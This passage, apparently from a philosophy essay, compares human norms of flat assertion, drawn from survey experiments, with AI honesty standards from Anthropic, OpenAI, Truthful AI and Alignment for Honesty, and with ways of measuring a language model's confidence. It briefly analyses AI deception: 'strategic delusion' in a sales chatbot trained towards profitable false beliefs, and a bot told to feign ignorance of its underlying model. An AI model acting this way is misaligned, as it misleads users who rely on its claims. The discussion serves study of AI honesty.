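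Marsili's condition is the most natural test of whether a statement is a lie, but it doesn't determine how dishonest the speaker is. Ana is being dishonest without lying if she knows that her neighbour will take "It's open" as certainty and that the difference between certainty and her actual confidence matters to him. This is usually less serious than a lie, but not always. Suppose Viktor's buyer plans to take the boat out to sea and won't have the engine checked if he is sure it has had an overhaul. If Viktor is only 60% confident that it has, answering "Yes" without qualification could be a worse wrong than many lies.

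## What experiments show about the standard people apply

Whether Ana overstates her confidence by saying "It's open" depends partly on what people expect of a flat assertion. Philosophers have mostly judged this by which sentences sound odd to them. Since 2013 some have asked ordinary people instead, usually by describing a speaker who has good evidence for something false and asking whether the speaker should say it.

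### Maria's watch

In *The test of truth*, Turri told 66 people in the United States about Maria, who owns too many watches to remember them all. She keeps an inventory that she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Some participants read that the inventory was right, and the others read that this was one of its rare mistakes. When Turri asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch, 3% of the first group and about 80% of the second said no.

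Maria has the same evidence and the same confidence in both stories, so a norm that depends only on these should permit her assertion in both or in neither. Turri concluded that people require assertions to be true, as the knowledge norm does. In a further experiment with 105 people, a curious neighbour, an insurance appraiser or a federal prosecutor asked the question, and the inventory was always wrong. Between 65% and 74% of each group said that Maria shouldn't say she had the watch, and the share was not significantly higher when more was at stake.

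Turri also asked 116 people to choose Maria's words from seven answers, which ran from "I definitely do have one" through "It's unclear" to "I definitely don't have one". When the inventory correctly listed the watch, the most common choice was "I do have one". When the inventory was wrong, the most common choice was "I probably do have one", and a surprising number of people wanted her to contradict the inventory. Maria couldn't follow this advice, because she couldn't tell the two situations apart. The participants seem to have used information she didn't have.

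Participants' answers to the true story count against a strict certainty standard. Almost everyone wanted Maria to give a flat or even an emphatic answer, although she knew that her inventory could be wrong. Beddor could reply that a mistake in such an accurate inventory was too unlikely to matter in conversation.

### What "should" means

Reuter and Brössel (2018) argue in *No Knowledge Required* that Turri's participants may have been judging how Maria could achieve her aim of telling her guest the truth, rather than whether she would break a rule. They use an example similar to this one. Tim leaves his keys in a drawer, and his sister moves them to a coat pocket. If someone asks whether Tim should look in the drawer, it is natural to say no, because he won't find them there, but he wouldn't break any rule by looking.

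In one study, 213 people read a version of the story in which Maria relies on a faulty database and has already told her guest that she has the watch. Some participants judged whether she *should* tell her guest this, and others judged whether she was *permitted* to. Some versions left out the remark that Maria knew the database was imperfect.

In *The norm of assertion*, Kneer also compared wordings, in two experiments with 337 and 350 people. In one of his stories, June reads a stopped station clock and concludes that it is 5:30, when it is 4:18. In another, Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because he doesn't know that she has replaced her Buick with a Mercedes. The table shows how many people approved of the false assertion in each case.

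| Study | Speaker's evidence | Question | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turri | Inventory she knows is imperfect | Should | About 20% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Database she knows is imperfect | Should | 19% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Database she knows is imperfect | Permitted | 77% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Database, imperfection not mentioned | Should | 63% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Database, imperfection not mentioned | Permitted | 88% |
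| Kneer | Station clock | Should | 65% |
| Kneer | Station clock | Permitted or appropriate | 85% |
| Kneer | Jill's old car | Should | 65% |
| Kneer | Jill's old car | Appropriate | 90% |

Mentioning that the database was imperfect greatly affected what people thought Maria should say. One participant explained that she shouldn't make a "definitive statement" if she knew the database wasn't completely reliable, which sounds like a certainty standard. But among people who read the same remark and were asked instead whether she was permitted to make the statement, 77% said yes. Many people may think that a hedge would be better but that a flat answer is allowed.

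In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri replies that Reuter and Brössel changed more of his story than they acknowledged, and reports a failed replication. He also argues that whether people think an assertion is justified depends heavily on whether it is true. If so, asking about justification doesn't remove the influence of truth.

Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, tested for the ambiguity. They repeated Turri's first experiment, and when people said that Maria shouldn't claim to have the watch, they asked them what they meant. Most meant that the claim wouldn't serve her aims, not that it would break a rule. Marsili and Wiegmann then changed the story, including its tenses, so that people would read the question as about what the rules allow. In this version, people's judgments overwhelmingly fitted norms that permit some false assertions.

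In *The distinctive "should" of assertability* (2017), Turri tried to show that "should" refers to a rule of assertion. Participants rated an assertion's truth, morality, rationality, politeness, legality and foolishness, and its truth best predicted whether they thought the speaker should make it. But this doesn't settle which meaning of "should" they had in mind, because someone advising Maria on how to give her guest the right answer would also care most about truth.

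### Breaking a rule or having an excuse

Defenders of the knowledge norm can say that Maria broke the rule but had a good excuse, and that people call her assertion permissible because they don't blame her. Turri tested a version of this idea with 65 people. Some read about Doreen, who drives at 60 miles an hour in a 55 zone because a mechanic accidentally made her speedometer inaccurate. Others read about Robert, who tells his guests there is a rare coin in his library, not knowing that a thief has just taken it.

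Almost nobody thought either of them deserved criticism. Only 49% said Doreen's speed was incorrect in any sense, though every participant had just agreed that it was over the limit. The figure for Robert's statement was 46%. Turri argues that many people deny that a rule has been broken when the person who broke it is blameless, and that they treat false assertions the same way as accidental speeding.

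In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili review this dispute, in which both have taken part. They argue that if people were only excusing speakers, about half should approve of well-supported false assertions, the same share that approved of Doreen's speeding, but the usual share is much higher. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the questions differed. If Turri had asked whether Doreen was "permitted" to drive at that speed, the share approving might have been different.

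Marsili and Wiegmann have better evidence. They let participants say that the speaker had broken a rule inadvertently. Offering that option had removed the effect in earlier experiments on blameless rule-breaking. In their study, almost nobody chose it, and most people said the speaker hadn't broken any rule.

Kneer also asked 297 people directly about blame, using a story about Julie, who says there is yoghurt in the fridge. In one version she has carelessly bought sour cream instead. People's judgments of whether she should say it, or whether it was appropriate, varied with whether they thought her belief was justified, and whether they thought someone could reproach her didn't explain the variation. So people who say that a speaker "should not" make a well-supported false assertion seem mostly to be judging the outcome, and people who allow it don't seem merely to be excusing the speaker.

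### How much evidence people require

Most participants didn't require knowledge either. In one version of Kneer's story about June, the stopped clock happens to show the right time. Only 38% of the people who answered the "should" question thought June knew the time, but 95% thought she should say it was 5:30.

Participants didn't think belief alone was enough to justify an assertion. Kneer told 149 people about Carlos, who is asked by a woman at an airport which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and looks at a monitor. When he found gate 24 on the list, 93% approved of his telling her "The flight to Paris leaves at gate 24." When he couldn't find the flight and went by a hunch, 16% approved, although 85% agreed that he believed what he said.

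Reuter and Brössel likewise found little support for true assertions that went against a speaker's evidence. In one of their stories, Robert says Jill is at a party, forgetting that she told him she wasn't going. She has changed her mind and is there, but only 17% of participants thought he was permitted to say so. When Jill had instead told him she would come but then stayed away, 81% thought he was permitted to say she was there.

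*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer 2021) repeated the stories about Jill's car and the airport gate in all three countries, in the participants' own languages. The analysis covered 461 people for the first story and 575 for the second.

| Assertion | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with good evidence (Jill's car) | 80% | 75% | 83% |
| With good evidence (airport list) | 96% | 99% | 96% |
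| With only a hunch (airport) | 12% | 7% | 2% |

These results suggest that people in all three countries require justified belief. But 80% of the Americans now said Bob should make the false claim about the car, compared with 65% in the earlier experiment, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. Kneer also warns against inferring a universal norm from three wealthy industrialised countries.

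The experiments also don't show how strong a speaker's evidence must be. Carlos either reads the gate on an official list or has a hunch. Ana's memory of a sign is weaker evidence than the list but stronger than a hunch, so people who think Carlos may state the gate when he has read the list, but not when he has a hunch, could still disagree about Ana.

### Knowledge compared with certainty

Turri, Friedman and Keefner, in *Knowledge Central*, compared certainty directly with knowledge and belief. In one story, Alicia visits a beach where a sign says the water is unsafe, but the health department has botched its test and the water is fine. She briefly examines the water and, depending on the version, "thinks", "knows" or "is certain" that it is safe. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that she should do things such as go swimming, tell other people that the water is safe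 and take down the sign. The average rating was 3.0 if she thought the water was safe, 3.7 if she was certain and 4.5 if she knew. In a later experiment, she tested the water with a portable kit, and the average rating was again higher for knowledge (4.5) than for certainty (3.7).

The advantage disappeared when acting on the belief was the cautious choice. For a man who concluded that a Ferris wheel was unsafe, the average was about 5.7 whether he knew it or was certain of it.

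When the story called Alicia certain, participants may have thought she had conviction without evidence, like the woman who was sure that her missing brother was alive. If so, they were rejecting subjective certainty as a sufficient basis for action but not as a requirement, since they rated Alicia about equally sure whether she "knew" or "was certain". Only two of the six statements about her concerned telling people that the water was safe, so the averages are a rough guide to assertion. Turri's hunter experiment is more relevant, since many participants said that the father should give a flat answer although he wasn't certain.

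Turri and colleagues also found that people don't always think equal probabilities justify the same decision. In their scenario, a taxi destroys a man's garden and he sues the Blue Cab Company. Some participants read that 80% of the cabs on the road were blue. Others read that a computer analysis of video footage made it 80% likely that this particular cab was blue. Both groups put the probability of a blue cab at a little under 80%, but the second group was more willing to make the company pay. Participants' views about whether the jurors knew which company was responsible explained the difference. In a parallel experiment, views about whether the jurors were certain didn't explain it. The participants were judging verdicts, but the lottery ticket and the newspaper raise the same problem for flat assertions.

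### How hearers judge confident speakers

People also enforce standards by choosing whom to trust. According to Kneer and Marsili, several studies have found that confident statements are more persuasive than hesitant ones, but that confidence can damage a speaker's reputation if she turns out to be wrong. Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that a confident witness caught in an error became less credible than a less confident one.

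This reaction makes sense. Suppose one witness says "The van was definitely white", another says "I think the van was white", and the van turns out to be grey. Jurors have learned that the first witness can sound sure and be wrong. The second witness has shown that she hedges when she is unsure, so jurors have more reason to rely on her when she says flatly that the driver had a beard.

Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, examined whether hearers want a speaker's confidence to match the truth or the evidence. Confident speakers lost some credibility when they said something true without good evidence, but not when they said something false with good evidence for it. This may be compatible with what happened to the confident witness, because people who can't see a speaker's evidence may treat an error as a sign that the evidence was poor.

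These results fit the calibrated-confidence standard better than one that requires only belief. But people can distrust a speaker without thinking her dishonest. When Olga the vet was overconfident but sincere, an owner who knew her record would have been right to discount her forecasts, even though Olga was not lying.

### From common standards to honesty

Turri, Kneer, and Reuter and Brössel asked participants what speakers should or may say, not whether the speakers were honest. Participants could disapprove of Carlos stating his hunch because he was careless, like the traveller who guessed when the last bus left, or because he misled the woman. He had just looked at the monitor, so she would naturally think he had read the gate number there. If he realised this and let her think so, he was dishonest even though he believed what he said.

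Common standards still matter to honesty, because an honest speaker has to consider how her listener will understand her. If most people think a collector may answer from her inventory, her guests have little reason to take "I do have one" as a claim to absolute certainty. However, the participants had read about the speaker's evidence, while real listeners often have to guess it from her words. Asking people how they interpret particular words, as Wark did with intelligence analysts, is a more direct way to learn what a flat assertion conveys.

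A standard that most people accept can still be bad. Suppose estate agents in some town regularly say "The roof is sound" without checking, and a survey finds that most residents think this is fine. Buyers who know the custom won't be deceived, but they can't learn anything about the roof from what an agent says. They would be better off if agents said "I haven't checked".

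## Standards of honesty proposed for AI systems

People learn the customs for flat assertions without written rules. AI companies have to be more explicit, because the people who train a chatbot decide which answers to reward. Since 2021, researchers and companies have proposed several standards of honesty for AI systems, and the standards differ in what they require before a system may assert something.

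Suppose Farid takes heart tablets, and his dentist has just prescribed an antibiotic. He asks a chatbot whether the two drugs interact dangerously, and the chatbot's model is 80% confident that they do. (People disagree about whether a model literally has confidence or beliefs, but several of the proposals assume that it has something like them.) The chatbot could answer "Yes", "Probably, so ask a pharmacist before you take them together" or "I don't know".

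### Calibration as part of honesty

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They said an honest assistant gives accurate information, is calibrated, and expresses its uncertainty without misleading people. It is also honest about itself, including about how much it knows, which takes more than imitating the way a humble expert talks.

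This definition covers both virtues that Bernard Williams separated, Sincerity and Accuracy. Olga, the overconfident vet, would fall short of this standard of honesty although she meant every word, which is an odd result for a person. The definition is more convenient for a machine, because a developer can compare a model's stated confidence with the right answers without finding out what the model believes. But a developer who learns only that a model has failed the standard won't know whether it misrepresented its confidence or was simply wrong.

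By this standard, the model should tell Farid "Probably". The warning about imitation also applies here, because a model that began every answer with "I may be wrong, but" would sound humble without telling Farid how far to trust this particular answer.

### Truthful systems and honest systems

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, keep honesty and accuracy apart. They define three properties:

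- **Truthful:** for every statement *S*, if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
- **Honest:** for every statement *S*, if the system states *S*, then it believes *S*.
- **Undeluded:** for every statement *S*, if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded must be truthful, since it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. An honest system with false beliefs can still say false things. Truthfulness doesn't strictly guarantee honesty either, because a system could state truths it doesn't believe, as Stella did in her biology lessons. Evans and colleagues still think a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest, presumably because a system that often said things it disbelieved could avoid falsehoods only if the beliefs it contradicted happened to be wrong each time.

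A system with no beliefs that never states anything has all three properties, so developers also have to aim for usefulness. Because nobody can talk at length without making mistakes, Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. They reserve "honest" for systems that never assert what they don't believe, a standard they think may be achievable.

They nevertheless recommend truthfulness as the standard for society to enforce. One reason is that an outsider can check whether a claim is true without settling what the model believes. If the rule concerned beliefs, a developer who wanted a lying system could make it so hard to interpret that nobody could find its beliefs. Another reason is that a system may have many interacting AI components, with no identifiable speaker that disbelieved what it said. Similarly, a company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something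 her colleagues know to be false, and people might then say that the company lied although she didn't.

### Believing what it pays to say

Evans and colleagues object that an honesty-only rule could encourage what they call "strategic delusion". Suppose a company trains a chatbot to sell mattresses, rewarding it for sales and penalising it for stating anything it doesn't believe. The false claim "This mattress cures back pain" sells a lot of mattresses, but the chatbot can make it without penalty only if it believes it. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, so it could push the chatbot towards the false belief, whether or not the developer intends this. Evans and colleagues also consider systems that change their own beliefs at the moment when a false statement would be useful.

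The father who left his son's school reports unopened did something similar on a small scale, and it seemed wrong to call him a liar. That judgment does little harm in a family. But if a product that talks to millions of people were held only to the same standard, a company could profit from the product's false beliefs.

Adding a calibration condition would help, since a chatbot that assigns 95% confidence to a false claim about back pain is overconfident. But the chatbot could be well calibrated overall and overconfident only in false claims about mattresses, which a tester would discover only by asking about mattresses.

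Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure to make it true, regardless of what the system believes. This is closer to Frankfurt's account of bullshit, as speech indifferent to the truth, than to Augustine's account of lying, in which the speaker believes one thing and says another. They object to enforcing honesty alone, but they think that certifying some systems as honest could be a useful part of a wider standard.

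### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. A ban on all falsehoods would be unworkable, because evaluators don't always know what is false, and a system can have excellent evidence for something that turns out to be untrue. Evaluators would instead consider what information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject and how high the field's standards are. They would ignore the system's reasons for making the statement, so a sincere belief would not excuse it.

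The acceptable risk would depend on the subject and on how confidently the system spoke, and it would shrink as AI improves. Evans and colleagues remark that even a claim more than 50% likely to be true could be unacceptable if the system suggested much more confidence than the claim deserved. A flat "Yes" to Farid might well be an example. If evaluators also thought the interaction only 80% likely, they could object that the answer failed to convey a one-in-five chance of error on a medical question.

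But the evaluators may have better evidence than the model. Suppose they look up the drugs and find that the interaction is well established. Then "Yes" is unlikely to be false, so it passes, even though the model was only 80% confident in it. A model that was 99% confident in a false claim would fail if a comparable system could have discovered the mistake. This standard is quite different from calibrated confidence, under which the first model overstated its confidence and the second expressed the confidence it had.

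On disputed questions, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfident claims and allowing suitably cautious ones. A system could say that minimum wages seem to it to rarely reduce employment much, though many people disagree, but it couldn't say flatly that they have no effect. Being cautious isn't the same as giving a probability. Someone who says he has weighed all the evidence and God is exactly 72% likely to exist is giving a probability with great confidence. A cautious speaker encourages the listener to look elsewhere as well.

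This could lead systems to put caveats on every sentence, which users might ignore as they do terms of service. Evans and colleagues expect users to avoid systems that talk that way, which would give developers a reason to save caveats for unusually doubtful claims. They also note that if "I think the drugs interact" is only a statement about the system, evaluators may have no way to check it. They suggest that evaluators could treat such a sentence as a direct claim about the world unless the system has clearly ruled that reading out. This would go too far if evaluators ignored the hedge altogether, since "I think" signals some doubt.

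A user can also ask further questions. Farid might ask whether a pharmacist would consider the answer misleading, or whether he would change his mind after a day's research. If the system answers these truthfully, users can discover much of what its first answer left out. Evans and colleagues call this "truthfulness amplification", and it helps only users who ask follow-up questions.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

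*Alignment for Honesty* (2023), by Yuqing Yang, Ethan Chern and colleagues, starts from a saying of Confucius about admitting what one doesn't know. It defines an honest model as one that answers a question if it knows the answer and otherwise admits that it doesn't. A response scores 1 if the model knows the answer and gets it right, or doesn't know it and says so, and 0 otherwise. The researchers can't observe a model's knowledge directly, so they estimate it from whether the model answers correctly.

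One proposed honesty score combines two measures. A model's "prudence" is the share of questions beyond its knowledge that it declines to answer, and its "over-conservativeness" is the share of questions within its knowledge that it declines. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If it declines 30 of the 40 it doesn't know and 12 of the 60 it does, its prudence is 0.75 and its over-conservativeness is 0.2, so it scores (0.75 + 0.8)/2 = 0.775. A model that always declined would score (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and so would one that never did.

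The scoring removes the advantage of staying silent that worried Evans and colleagues. But it fits Farid's case poorly because the basic definition divides questions into known and unknown. A developer has to classify the drug interaction as one or the other, even at 80% confidence. The honest answer is then either "Yes" or "I don't know", and neither tells Farid that the interaction is likely but unconfirmed. Yang and colleagues partly make up for this by also training some models to state their confidence.

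### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character it wants its models to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith place honesty under being "broadly ethical", which ranks above being helpful. They combine a belief condition with a calibration condition. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. Its uncertainty should also fit the evidence, even where official bodies take a different view, and it should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

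Under the first condition, the model may answer "Yes" to Farid if 80% confidence amounts to belief, but under the second it must not, at least if he will take "Yes" as settling the matter. "I don't know" would understate the model's confidence, so it should say something like "Probably". It should also mention the pharmacist, because it has a weaker duty to volunteer useful information.

The standard is stricter than ordinary human morality in one respect, because it rules out even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. It doesn't cover performative assertions, which both sides understand are not the speaker's own view. Claude could, for example, write a line for a play in which a quack tells a patient that any two pills are safe together. An actor on stage and a teacher who says "Assume that creationism is true" are likewise not expressing their own views. The exemption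 depends on what both parties understand, so a company that uses Claude in its own product can't invoke it to deceive a customer. The company can give Claude another name and have it decline to discuss which model it is, but Claude shouldn't deny being Claude.

Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer cultivating judgement to laying down rules, and one of their reasons applies to hedging. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this does the person no good, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Sending Farid to a pharmacist is justified because the pharmacist can resolve a real doubt, but sending him there to ask what an antibiotic is would only protect the speaker.

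### OpenAI's Model Spec

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) told them that, by default, they should not mislead people, either by making intentionally untrue statements or by withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding. Like Anthropic, it ruled out white lies. If a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the model shouldn't reassure him by saying it is sure she will. OpenAI made an exception for cases where nobody expects the truth, such as invented statistics in a satirical article.

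But explicit instructions could override the rule against lying. In one example, a developer has built a bot called Fred on OpenAI's GPT-4 and wants to keep the underlying model secret. When a user asks about it, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure. The user hasn't agreed to any pretence, so this is an insincere claim of ignorance, much like the factory manager's "I think they may be considering it". OpenAI preferred refusing to answer over lying, and lying over revealing confidential information, but it allowed a lie only to protect instructions explicitly marked as confidential. On this point its standard was weaker than the plain belief standard.

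In its guidance on uncertainty, OpenAI wrote that a model should express its doubts whenever they would, or should, influence what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. It ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

What the model should tell Farid depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, which the ranking doesn't show. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 2, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0 and a hedged wrong answer −1. At 80% confidence, hedging has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a confident wrong answer is worth −3, "Yes" has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, so the model should say it without hedging. If a confident wrong answer is worth −10, "Yes" has an expected value of 1.6 −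 2 = −0.4, which is worse than not answering. The instruction about serious harm suggests a large penalty for a confident wrong answer to a question about drugs, which favours "Probably".

In a similar example, someone complained of dizziness on standing up. OpenAI wanted its models to describe a likely cause and say when to see a doctor, and counted "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation. When someone sent a blurred photograph of a pill bottle, OpenAI also counted "It looks like ibuprofen" as a violation, despite the hedge, because the model could ask for the name on the label. Likewise, a model that could look up Farid's two drugs would do better to check than to try to express its doubt precisely.

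The ranking depends on results as well as honesty, so a lucky guess stated with full confidence would count as the best outcome, even though the model would have conveyed more confidence than it had. OpenAI also called it a minor fault to give a correct, well-known hash (a string of characters that a program computes from a text) with the words "If I remember correctly". That criticism is fair if the model is sure of the hash, but if it is unsure, faithful expression requires the hedge.

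The 2025 rules also told models, by default, to avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. They recommended phrases such as "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" for a leading guess that might well be wrong. These phrases suit ordinary conversation, but Wark's intelligence analysts differed widely over how much confidence "believe" conveys. Farid would learn more from "I'm about 80% sure", which seems worth the slight awkwardness in a medical answer.

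In October 2026 the company replaced these rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The earlier version already included a principle that models should be forthright about their knowledge, confidence and actions, so the new version states much the same idea more prominently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Users can still explicitly override "user-level" principles, the category that included the rule against lying in 2025.

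The new version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, which could matter if Farid demands a single word. Mowshowitz quotes a passage saying that the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, as well as what the user seems to want immediately. Farid presumably asks for one word because he wants to know quickly whether he can take his tablets. If he knew there was a 20% chance that the warning was mistaken, he could, for instance, phone the pharmacist before skipping a dose.

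Both companies describe what they want from their models, but neither guarantees that it has succeeded. Askell and Carlsmith concede that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a similar admission from OpenAI about its models now in use.

### Seven answers to Farid

The table applies the standards to a flat "Yes", assuming that Farid will take it as settled.

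| Standard | What a flat "Yes" requires | Result at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Accuracy, and words that convey calibrated confidence | Too strong; say "Probably" |
| Honesty as Evans and colleagues define it | Belief | Allowed if 80% is enough for belief |
| Avoiding negligent falsehoods | No unacceptable risk of falsehood that AI could have recognised | Depends on the evaluators' evidence |
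| *Alignment for Honesty* | Knowledge, estimated from correct answers | Allowed if the answer counts as known; otherwise "I don't know" |
| Anthropic's constitution | Belief, and no more confidence conveyed than the model has | Too strong; say "Probably" |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | No doubts that should affect what the user does | Too strong; hedge and suggest checking |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2026 | Truthfulness about what the model knows and is uncertain about | Probably too strong; mention the doubt |

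The case is more serious if the model is 80% confident that the drugs do *not* interact and answers "No". Among a hundred people who act on a flat "No" to such questions, about 20 would take a dangerous combination, whereas a flat "Yes" would lead about 20 in a hundred to avoid a safe one. Both answers overstate the model's confidence by 20 percentage points, so a calibration condition applies equally to both. OpenAI's test and the adjustable threshold for negligence don't, because they depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Even "Probably not" would be a poor answer without advice to check first.

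### Why none of them requires certainty

None of these standards requires a system to be certain of everything it asserts. Evans and colleagues reject perfect truthfulness as impossible in practice, and they think it would be unfair to penalise a system for a false statement that all the available information supported. OpenAI prefers a hedged right answer to no answer. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to help people in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way", because much of Claude's value comes from frank and substantive help.

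There is still a case for holding AI systems to a higher standard than people. Evans and colleagues point out that one system can mislead millions of people, and that AI systems might consistently meet standards that people can't. Monitoring them may be cheaper, and their freedom to lie is less worth protecting. They can also add "probably" without effort, though reading it takes some attention. These are good reasons to demand more evidence and more careful wording, but not to require a system to stay silent when it is 99% confident, which would deprive millions of people of useful answers.

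Evans and colleagues come closest to a certainty standard when they observe that a system that is "at all uncertain" can decline to answer or note its uncertainty. They offer this as an optional way to avoid serious falsehoods. The constitution's calibration condition can have a similar effect on unhedged assertions. If a user takes "Yes" to leave no room for doubt, the model needs to be nearly certain before saying it. The model can still share less certain beliefs if it hedges them.

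### Can belief and calibration conflict?

A model can satisfy the belief condition but fail the calibration condition. This happens if it believes the drugs interact, is 80% confident that they do, and answers Farid with a flat "Yes". The two conditions don't conflict in this case, because "Probably" would satisfy both. Each condition only restricts what a model may say, so they conflict only when nothing it can say satisfies both.

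An instruction to answer in one word seems to create such a case, because "No" contradicts what the model believes and "Yes" sounds too sure. But the model can decline the one-word format and add a few words. It doesn't need to if Farid has asked for its best guess, because he will then hear "Yes" as a guess, as Nell did when Tom named a horse.

The conflict between reporting confidence faithfully and informing users accurately is harder to avoid when the model's confidence is miscalibrated. Suppose a model is 95% confident about each of a thousand drug interactions but is right about only 800 of them. If it says "95%", it reports its confidence faithfully but misinforms its users. If its developers add a program that changes every "95%" to "80%", users get the right odds, but the number no longer expresses the model's confidence.

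Askell and Carlsmith's wording suggests a better solution, since they want the uncertainty itself to fit the evidence. If training lowers the model's confidence to 80%, its words can be both faithful and calibrated. Until then, one might treat the model and the correcting program together as the speaker, as people do when they say a company lied. Farid relies on the combined system and needs its "80%" claims to be true about 80% of the time.

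## Whether a language model has beliefs or confidence to be honest about

Most honesty standards for AI systems require a model's words to match its beliefs or its confidence. The example of Farid's heart tablets assumed that the model was 80% confident of a dangerous interaction. To check whether its answer is honest, a developer has to identify something in the model that amounts to 80% confidence. Evans and colleagues recommended enforcing truthfulness partly to avoid this problem, but developers who use a standard of belief or calibrated confidence have to solve it.

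### Four ways to measure a model's confidence

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

A developer who asks a language model "Do these drugs interact dangerously?" can look up the probability of "Yes" as the next token. She can also ask the question many times and count how often the answers agree. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, which suggests a confidence of about 95%. Or she can simply ask the model for a percentage.

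The remaining method uses the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. Researchers record the activations for many sentences that they know to be true or false, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the true sentences from the false ones by their activations. The probe's score for a new sentence is another possible measure of confidence.

Suppose the developer tries all four methods on Farid's question and gets these invented readings.

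| Measure | What the developer does | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | 80% |
| Agreement | Asks ten times and counts the answers that warn of an interaction | 90% |
| Stated percentage | Asks the model how sure it is | 95% |
| Classifier | Scores the activations | 65% |

"I'm about 80% sure" matches the token probability, but it is 15 points higher than the classifier's reading and 15 points lower than the stated percentage. If the model answers "Yes" and Farid takes that as certainty, the answer overstates the model's confidence by 5 to 35 points, depending on the measure. Until the developer chooses a measure, there is no single confidence value for the model's words to match.

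Different measures of a model's confidence also diverge in practice. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, gave multiple-choice questions in seven languages to 23 versions of small and medium-sized models. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten answers, then hedges such as "probably", and finally stated percentages. When a few of the models answered without a list of options, hedges did better than token probabilities, which in that setting partly reflect how predictable the wording is.

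Some models expressed less than 25% confidence in an answer they had picked from four options. Anyone with so little confidence in one option would have to think another more likely, so these figures can hardly be the confidence behind the models' choices.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers shows how settled an answer is, which may have little to do with whether it is right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to two models. One model made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three further attempts. A person with a firm misconception would do the same, so agreement could still be a fair measure of confidence. Stated confidence percentages were somewhat unstable, changing by 4 to 8 points on average between equivalent requests about the same answers.

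A classifier can also find information that a model's stated confidence leaves out. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Classifiers separated right from wrong answers to the same questions with scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much larger models may state their confidence more accurately.

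There is also no agreed best measure of confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that whether token probabilities or stated confidence ranks higher can depend on how the two are compared, even for identical answers. In a small test on hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement correlated best with correctness, while stated confidence was best for choosing which answers to withhold, though the margins of error were wide.

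### Is any of these a credence?

A number can help predict a model's errors without being the model's credence. Keeling and Street take a credence to be a mental state that, together with desires, explains what someone does. They think researchers who ascribe credences to models usually mean it literally, and that models may well have credences. But they argue that even if models do, the usual measures might miss them.

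A stated percentage comes from a random draw, so the model might have given a different one. How often repeated answers agree depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Suppose the odds of "Yes" against "No" are 4 to 1 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, so 94% of the answers will be "Yes". Doubling it reduces the odds to their square root, 2 to 1, so 67% will be "Yes". Changing this setting surely doesn't change what the model thinks about the drugs. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, but they still see no positive reason to think that the answers would then reveal a credence.

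Token probabilities have a different problem, which is that they concern words, while credences concern claims. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way of getting from one to the other. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?", let *a* be the total probability of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "sure", and let *d* be the total for all the ways of dissenting. The model's credence in *p* is then
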